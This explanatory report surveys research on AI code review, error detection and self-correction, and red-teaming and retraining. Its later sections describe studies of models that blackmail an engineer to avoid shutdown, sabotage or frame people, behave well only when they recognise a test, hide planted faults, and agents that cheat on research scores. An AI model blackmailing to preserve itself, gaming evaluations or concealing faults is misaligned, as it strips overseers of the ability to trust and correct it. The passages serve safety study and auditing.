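Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build maintainers' judgement into the benchmark. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any blocking requirement. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score that also depends on qualities such as readability. For complex tasks, an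 AI model adapts the tests to the agent's code, so that a good solution doesn't fail because of a function's name.

In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was exactly what the task required, but the solution scored zero. If someone later changed where the new function sends its text, the first line of the warning would go to one place and the rest to another.

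Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger changes, more projects and more blocking requirements. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, so if the instructions describe a bug in one place and neighbouring code has the same bug, the agent should repair both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1%, for Fable 5.2.

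Fable's 49.1% is a score in which a mergeable solution can still lose points for quality, so the share of its changes that met every blocking requirement must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The score also covers performance improvements and other work besides fixing bugs, so it isn't a repair rate. The standard is in some ways stricter than the one that projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and Cognition often found that the merged code had missed unusual cases.

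### Both abilities on the same bugs

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and repair on the same 173 faulty programs, which AI models had written to solve 76 competition-style puzzles. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests for its puzzle, so it is partly right and its bug isn't obvious. The 12 models in the study had to say whether a program was faulty, write a test that exposed the bug, or repair the program so that it passed every official test.

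| Task | Average of 12 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the program is faulty | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Say so and write a test that exposes the bug | 49.9% | 59.0% |
| Write such a test after learning that there is a bug | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Repair the program after learning that there is a bug | 47.6% | 70.5% |
| Repair it with the help of a test from an earlier task | 45.9% | 71.0% |

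On average, the models recognised 71.4% of the faulty programs but repaired only 47.6%, even though the repair task told them that a bug existed. A correct verdict is weak evidence of detection, though, because the scores seem to cover only the faulty programs, so a model could get 100% by calling every program faulty. A test that exposes the bug is much better evidence, because the faulty program has to fail it and a correct program has to pass it. The fairest comparison is between exposing and repairing a bug when the model knows there is one. The models still exposed bugs more often than they repaired them, by about 14 percentage points.

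Gemini 3 Flash was instead better at repair, fixing 70.5% of the programs and exposing the bug in 63.0%. The stronger ability therefore depends on the model, as it did for the security agents on BountyBench.

A wrong diagnosis can also make a repair worse. The models' average repair success, scored by puzzle, fell from 58.6% to 51.8% when they had to write their own test first and work from it. When their tests exposed the bug, they helped at least as much as tests the models were given, but when their tests missed it, the models did worse than with no test. An AI reviewer that misunderstands a bug and then edits the code to match its own comment could have the same problem.

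Some of the repairs may not have involved finding the bug. The models solved 63.1% of the puzzles from scratch, slightly more than they repaired, so a model could sometimes have ignored the faulty program and written a new one. That works for a short puzzle with a complete description, but rarely for a pull request to a large project, where the new code has to fit the code around it.

The closest comparison on real pull requests comes from CR-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, which share many of the same bugs. The best reviewers detected about 33% of the defects in CR-Bench, while by February 2026 the best agents had solved 80.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Pereira and colleagues warn that these scores aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't establish that AI is far better at repairing these bugs than at noticing them. The repair agents start with a description of the problem, while the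 reviewers start with a pull request that may look perfectly sound. CR-Bench also uses only 174 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and the 80.9% is affected by the flawed tests and memorisation that OpenAI described. The gap mostly reflects how much a good bug report helps, much as a crash log helps an agent patch a vulnerability.

Multiplying the two scores wouldn't give a reliable end-to-end rate either, because reviewers probably notice the easier defects. A rough calculation can still show which ability limits a reviewer more. Suppose a reviewer notices 33% of defects, half of its edits are correct, and the defects it misses would be no harder to fix. It repairs about 17% of all defects. Perfect edits would raise that to 33%, and perfect detection would raise it to 50%. On these assumptions, a reviewer that notices 33% of defects would gain more from better detection than from better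 edits, unless fewer than a third of its edits were correct.

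## Can language models correct errors in reasoning once the errors are pointed out?

Language models can often correct reasoning errors once the errors are pointed out, but less reliably than the best-known results suggest. In the main experiment on this question, a model corrected about twice as many wrong answers when it restarted from the faulty step as when it restarted from a random one, but on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Several researchers have concluded that language models correct reasoning errors more easily than they find them, much as agents do with software vulnerabilities. Their evidence shows that finding the error is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that correcting it is easy.

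### One wrong step, three tasks

Suppose a conference has 12 boxes of 25 badges. Forty badges are damaged, and the organisers share the rest equally among four desks. Each desk then hands out 15. A model works out how many badges each desk has left:

1. 12 × 25 = 300 badges.
2. 300 − 40 = 260 usable badges.
3. 260 ÷ 4 = 60 badges for each desk.
4. 60 − 15 = 45 badges left.

Step 3 should give 65, so the right answer is 50. Step 4 subtracts correctly, but from a wrong number. Researchers can now give a model one of three instructions:

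- **"Find it."** The model has to name step 3, not just say that the answer is wrong.
- **"Fix it."** The model has to reach 50. It may spot the bad division, or it may solve the whole problem again without noticing what went wrong.
- **"Fix it, the error is in step 3."** The model can keep the first two steps and redo one division. It also learns for certain that its answer is wrong.

A model that gets the second instruction after a correct solution may change the answer to a wrong one.

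### Judging an answer and explaining its faults

A model may rate an answer as bad without being able to explain why. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared models' ability to write an answer, judge whether it has flaws, and write a critique that names a flaw, mostly using summaries of short texts. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them using either the model's own estimate of which was more likely to be flawed or people's ratings of the flaws that its critiques had named. If the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, the model was probably detecting flaws that it didn't put into words.

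The estimates did better than the critiques on summaries, and the difference stayed roughly constant as the models got larger. The estimates also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. Even where the estimates did better, the model may not have detected a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might have recognised the style of a person who tended to write weak summaries.

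They also tested whether critiques help a model revise its work. Larger models improved their summaries and small ones hardly did. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions with no critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well, so some of the improvement probably came from having more attempts. The critiques clearly helped people, who found 45% of the flaws planted in deliberately misleading summaries with them and 27% without.

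Two years later, OpenAI trained a stronger critic for code, called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained the critic to write reviews that people rated highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, even though the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases.

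CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints more often than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that caught more real bugs also tended to report more nonexistent ones. The natural bugs were all mistakes that somebody had already noticed, so they were probably easier to catch than a random sample would have been. The study measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether the critiques would have led to correct fixes.

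### Asking a model to check its own answer

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. In the earlier experiments, the software compared each answer with the key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the key. Without it, the model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again.

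| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing lowered the score in every row unless the software had the answer key. A little algebra shows why this happens so easily. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after the review is then

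*a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r*

and it goes up only if *(1 − a)r* is greater than *as*. A model that is usually right has few answers to repair and many to spoil. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 mathematics questions correctly at first and 183 after one review, so it must have spoiled at least eight right answers. The answer key makes *s* zero, because the software never asks the model to reconsider a right answer.

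Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The results support this, but the answer key both supplied the missing judgement and gave the model extra attempts at the questions it had got wrong. On a multiple-choice question, even a guess is more likely to succeed once one wrong option is ruled out.

Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to poor instructions. In an earlier writing experiment, the prompt asking the model to review its answer explained the task better than the original prompt did. With those prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

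### How much does the location help?

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model to five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. For four kinds of puzzle, people without special training marked the solutions and agreed almost perfectly. The best language model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

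To test correction, Tyen and colleagues kept the steps before the mistake and had PaLM 2 rewrite the wrong step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one. PaLM 2 then continued from the new step to a final answer. In the badge problem, this would mean keeping steps 1 and 2 and replacing step 3. The researchers never gave the model a description of the error. For comparison, they also restarted solutions from a randomly chosen step.

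PaLM 2 made these corrections, so the relevant comparison is with its own scores for locating errors, not GPT-4's 52.9%. The PaLM 2 scores below come from whichever of three prompting methods located errors best in each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Located the error | Corrected from the true location | Corrected from a random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 16.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 55.7% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
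| Logical deduction | 38.0% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 23.7% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 17.9% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of an error rather than a random location raised the number of corrections by 1.7 to 3.5 times, so knowing where the error is clearly helps. But PaLM 2 did not correct errors much more often than it located them. With its best prompts, it was better at locating errors than correcting them in three of the five puzzles. With the simplest prompt, it located only 7% to 22% of errors and was better at correcting them in four puzzles. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence about PaLM 2, which was poor at both tasks.

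Whether this kind of correction is worth using depends on how accurate the model already is. In the object-tracking puzzle, restarting from the true location of the error corrected 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that this would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By the formula above, the break-even accuracy is about 87%. This figure is rough because the 6.7% represents only three of 45 right answers.

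A system can benefit from being told where its errors are even if the locations are sometimes wrong. When Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of different quality, the system corrected more answers than it spoiled on most of the puzzles once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. They also trained a small model to find errors. It beat PaLM 2 given the simplest prompt on four puzzles, but its accuracy was between 6% and 38%, well below that threshold.

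Later work supports the view that locating errors is hard. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution even when given a correct solution to the same problem. Finding the first error also matters for the repair. When researchers in *FoE* (2026) corrected a later error but left the earlier one that had caused it, the model went on to make new, related errors. This resembles symptom suppression in software. If someone changed the 45 in step 4 to 50 but left the 60 in step 3, any later calculation using the number of badges per desk would still be wrong.

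### Corrections without a diagnosis

Li separately measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat detect, locate and correct errors. Each model attempted 500 school mathematics problems, and Li then tested it on the ones it had got wrong. All three models are old or weak by current standards.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own hint | Corrected within three rounds |
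|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Two of the models recognised errors far more often than they corrected them, the opposite of the pattern described in Tyen and colleagues' title. Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, corrected almost three times as many errors as it recognised. The detection scores cover only wrong answers, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at detecting errors.

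The hint, which gave the step that the model itself had identified as wrong, made GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku worse at correcting their errors. Li writes in the abstract that it did this to all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from five to eight out of 30. These results don't contradict those of Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location. A wrong location can easily mislead a model, just as wrong tests misled models repairing the puzzle programs in VIBEPASS.

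Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder for them to correct. This is plausible because GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors were mostly in calculation, while DeepSeek-Chat's were mostly in understanding or logic. However, the models classified their own errors, and 30 errors are too few to test the claim. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Li also tried the method only on wrong answers, so the high scores after three rounds don't show how many right answers it would have made wrong.

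Models also sometimes correct a socially biased answer without being able to identify the bias. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, used questions such as which of two people, Mark or Margaret, lacks empathy, when the text gives no evidence about either. After answering, the model was reminded to avoid stereotypes and could answer again. When it successfully corrected its answer, it also correctly identified whether a text stereotyped a particular group only 66.6% of the time for gender, 64.9% for age and 63.2% for nationality.

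The diagnosis was a yes-or-no question, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model could also give the unbiased answer by choosing "Not answerable" whenever it saw a reminder about bias. Liu and colleagues found that training examples explaining the stereotype often made self-correction worse, a further sign of such shortcuts. They studied only small models, with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may behave differently.

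### A model's own errors and other people's

Sometimes a model can recognise and correct an error but doesn't check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model explains that the answer is 2 when the user wrote the 3, but ends its reply without correcting the error when the 3 is in its own reply.

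Tsui defines the blind spot as

*1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)*

so a model that does equally well in both cases has a blind spot of zero. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Its average over three sets of questions was 41.4%. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning averaged 64.5%.

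Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word doesn't reveal where the error is, or even that there is one, so these models could evidently find and correct many of the errors once prompted to reconsider. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, about the same as the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering.

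Reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1 had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data. Typical training examples for ordinary chat models contain hardly any words such as "Wait" and "However", while the median example contains 30 in one large collection of reasoning examples and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%, which supports the explanation.

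The 64.5% doesn't measure how often models overlook their own errors in normal use, because Tsui planted most of the errors, many of them in questions the models could easily answer. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had actually made and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as someone else's. The test also changes both the apparent author of the error and its position. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while an error in the model's own reply comes partway through it. Tsui notes that the design can't separate these two effects.

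*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models can recover from a planted error without showing the correction in their working. The researchers inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working that a model writes before its final answer. In 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their working but still gave the right final answer. They explicitly corrected the error in their working in fewer than 6% of problems. Another model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 42.7% of these problems and in 81.9% of a harder set.

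The models seldom recovered from their own mistakes. In unaltered runs, they reached a right answer after wrong working in at most 1.9% of problems. That share is low partly because the models made few mistakes in their working. Phan and colleagues' figures imply that when the working was wrong, the models recovered in 0% to 11% of cases.

The difference between planted and natural errors makes sense because a planted slip interrupts reasoning the model could have done correctly, while its own mistakes tend to come where its knowledge or understanding is weak. Tests with planted errors are useful for finding out whether a model checks its work, but they probably overstate how often that checking would correct a wrong answer of its own.

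### Checking each step with outside help

Some newer systems check the reasoning step by step with outside tools, so the model doesn't have to judge all of it alone. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, tested one on models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT families. It works as follows:

1. One agent turns the solution into an ordered list of claims.
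2. Another checks the claims in order, with mathematical software where needed, and stops at the first one that fails.
3. A third explains the failure.
4. A fourth redoes the solution from that point, and the process starts again.

On the badge problem, the system would stop at 260 ÷ 4 = 60 and never examine step 4. It can also catch omissions that checking the final answer would miss. Suppose a solution lists 2 and −1 as the roots of an equation but leaves out −2. Both listed roots satisfy the equation, so only checking whether the list is complete would reveal the mistake.

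The system averaged 63.8% accuracy on five difficult sets of problems, compared with 50.3% for the best other correction method Zou and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that locating the first error and restarting there works with recent models. The mathematical software may account for part of the gain, because it can do exact calculations that the model might get wrong. Zou and colleagues also prove that a solution is correct and complete if every claim passes, but they assume that the claims cover everything important and that each check is reliable, which are both hard to guarantee in practice.

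The method in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks a model's reasoning as the model writes it. When the checking program finds an error, the software deletes the last few words and lets the model continue from there. This raised the accuracy of three open models on 2,700 easy to intermediate mathematics problems and increased the average length of their answers by only 6% to 7%. The program cannot evaluate ordinary prose, so it misses errors written that way.

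### Scoring a critique by the revised answer

A critique can sound sensible and still lead to a worse answer, so some researchers train critics based on how their critiques change a model's answers. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a model writes several revised answers in response to each critique, and the critic's reward depends on whether a judge prefers them to the original. On the badge problem, "check the division in step 3" would probably receive a higher reward than "explain your working more clearly".

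This reward doesn't necessarily teach the critic to recognise whether an answer is right. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that critics trained only on the revised answers became either too cautious, encouraging the other model to leave its answers alone, or too aggressive. It therefore trains the critic first to tell right answers from wrong ones, and then to give useful advice without losing that ability. *RefCritic* (2025) instead rewards correct verdicts and better revisions together. Its critic could also identify the wrong step in a solution, although it was never trained on labels for individual steps.

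A good revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, either. If a critic wrongly blames step 2 and the other model responds by solving the whole badge problem again, the answer may still improve to 50. A reward based only on improvement would then encourage a false diagnosis. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for open-ended writing, where no answer key exists:

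- The first rates the critique by itself, for example on whether it is specific and accurate.
- The second compares the original and revised answers without looking at the critique.
- The third considers everything together: whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that part of the answer improved.

Only the combined reward would both expose the false diagnosis of step 2 and measure whether the revision helped. It still relies on a judge model to identify a real weakness, so a weak judge could reward mistaken critiques.

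A model also needs to ignore criticism that is wrong. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models on scientific questions with feedback that randomly supports, opposes or takes no side on their first answer. It scores four outcomes separately: repairing a wrong answer, giving up a right one under pressure, staying right and staying wrong. A reward based only on the final answer would not distinguish a repaired answer from one that was right from the start, or a right answer given up from one that was never right. Separate scores let training encourage repairs (a higher *r*) and discourage spoiled answers (a lower *s*) at the same time.

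## When red-teaming finds a fault in an AI model, does retraining remove it?

Retraining usually makes an AI model behave better on the tests that exposed a fault, but the fault often survives in situations the tests don't cover. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on situations similar to those in their tests. This almost eliminated the fault from the tests, but the model did no better on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical problems worked just as well on the tests and also improved its results on an audit.

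### Search, retrain, test again

Red-teaming and repair form a loop:

1. People or other AI models search for situations in which the model misbehaves.
2. The developers change the model's training, or add a filter that blocks certain requests or replies.
3. They test the model again, ideally in situations that played no part in the repair.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on automating the search for faults, describes using one language model to write test inputs for another.

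Suppose the conference with the badge program also has a chatbot that answers visitors' questions. Testers find that when a visitor insists the opening talk starts at 10, the chatbot agrees, although it starts at 9. The developers train it on hundreds of conversations in which it politely sticks to the right time. It now passes every test about times, but it still gives way when a visitor wrongly insists that the lunch contains no nuts. As with symptom suppression in software, the training fixed the behaviour the testers found but not the general tendency to agree with people who are wrong. The training can also go too far, so that the chatbot contradicts a visitor who has correctly noticed a change in the programme.

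A filter could instead compare each reply with the programme and block any that gives a wrong time, but the chatbot itself would be just as likely to agree as before.

In the badge program, a programmer can open `store_name` and correct the line that copies the name. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of parameters, called weights, which researchers can't yet read as they would read a program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two reasons. Each neuron, the basic unit of the network, takes part in several computations. Large weights can also connect parts of the network that are never active together, so a connection that looks important may do nothing useful.

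Developers change a model mostly by training it on examples, but the examples don't fully determine what it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. The same retraining can therefore affect two models differently.

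### How many planted faults do auditing agents find?

Developers need to know about a fault before they can train against it. Researchers measure how well AI agents find faults by planting faults in models and asking an agent to investigate without telling it what to look for. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

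In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 14 faults. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each fault in two ways, with example conversations and with documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the fault, which made 56 models. The investigator, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and made ten guesses about its fault. It succeeded if another AI model judged any of them correct.

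The agent identified the fault in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best of 12 additional tools. It did worst on the quarter of the models that had learned their faults from example conversations and had received the more effective training against confessing. On these models, it succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

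Sometimes the agent had good evidence of a fault but misdiagnosed it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent could read summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A developer who trusted that diagnosis would train the model against the wrong fault.

These rates could be too low for current systems, since Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. But the scoring was lenient, because the agent got credit if any one of its ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

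In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also counted false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Five models is a very small sample, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

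### Training on the test, or on something else

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models threatened to reveal it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this fault from its own models. The company's shorter account, also called *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

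Kutasov and colleagues first looked for the cause. Safety training or another part of training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had read, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the dilemmas the model acted by itself and used tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of the Claude character.

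The researchers then gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training and tested them on three dilemmas that offered the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
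| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in almost the same situation removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Training on examples that also gave good reasons removed most of it. However, training on similar dilemmas did not improve the models' results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of repair risky because it makes the fault harder to detect while doing little to reduce misbehaviour in general.

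In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI never has to act. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of dilemmas similar to the tests. The model trained on the advice conversations also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. Because the conversations look so unlike the tests, the improvement is hard to explain as practice for the tests.

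Most of the gain on the tests came from the quality of the answers rather than their subject matter. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unfamiliar subject matter mainly gives more reason to expect the improvement to carry over to other situations.

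In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model that had not yet had any safety training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of them about blackmail, and then on ordinary conversations. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error. A 19% rate is still unsafe, but Anthropic uses these documents alongside other training.

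Anthropic's released models provide a second comparison. According to its shorter account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models did. Opus 4.5 and later models had no such training, so their perfect scores are better evidence of a real repair. However, their training data may have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which Anthropic had published by then. Kutasov and colleagues used older models in their experiments partly to rule this out.

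All these results come from the company that built the models and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations where Claude, acting on its own, would still do serious harm. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

### Better behaviour, or better recognition of tests?

A model can pass a repeat test because it recognises the test. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. This is only a rough estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test. The true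 rate may be higher, because the change only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, but editing a model's internal signals can also have other effects.

The problem appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. In 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit conversations, its internal signals suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

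When a model can tell that it is being tested, it is hard to compare its behaviour before and after a repair. If the newer model misbehaves in fewer tests but also recognises more of them as tests, the improvement could come from the repair or from the greater awareness. To separate the two, researchers would need to hold awareness constant or use situations the model can't tell from real ones.

### Ten measurable failures

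AI agents can now do much of this repair work themselves, at least when there is a reliable test for the fault. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, social bias and making claims that a source doesn't support.

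Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an AI monitor, which checked for forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received its scores and tried again. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

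*(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)*

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The software then combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which rewards similar progress on all of them. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

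For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original's size. In a separate audit, an AI model invented new conversations to provoke the fault, and the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. Some of the unseen benchmarks were more demanding than others. For example, the power-seeking benchmark used different games from the same collection, while the social bias benchmark used a new kind of writing task.

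When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the repair didn't generalise beyond it. This supports what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained Claude on situations close to the test. A model can pass one test in many ways without improving, but it has fewer ways to do so when several tests check for the same fault differently.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 human researchers who had each written about at least one of the faults had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

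Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The researchers never saw their results and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its score is probably luck. The result is good evidence that cheap, repeated experiments work, but weak evidence that the agents have better ideas. However, giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

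Chen and colleagues call these ten faults "well-characterized", meaning that researchers already know what they look like and have benchmarks that measure them. Some faults are too new or rare to have a benchmark, and an agent has nothing to optimise against until somebody finds and defines them. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent usually failed to find undefined faults when it had only ordinary conversation to work with. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so an agent couldn't test hundreds of repairs at half an hour each. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

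A benchmark can also fail to capture the fault it is supposed to measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did alignment research. The scores often failed to capture the purpose of the task, and the agents sometimes cheated openly to raise them. Chen and colleagues' software flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from those 39 attempts.

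In a first trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had used the audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% probably overstates how well the repair would work elsewhere.

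### What else a repair changes

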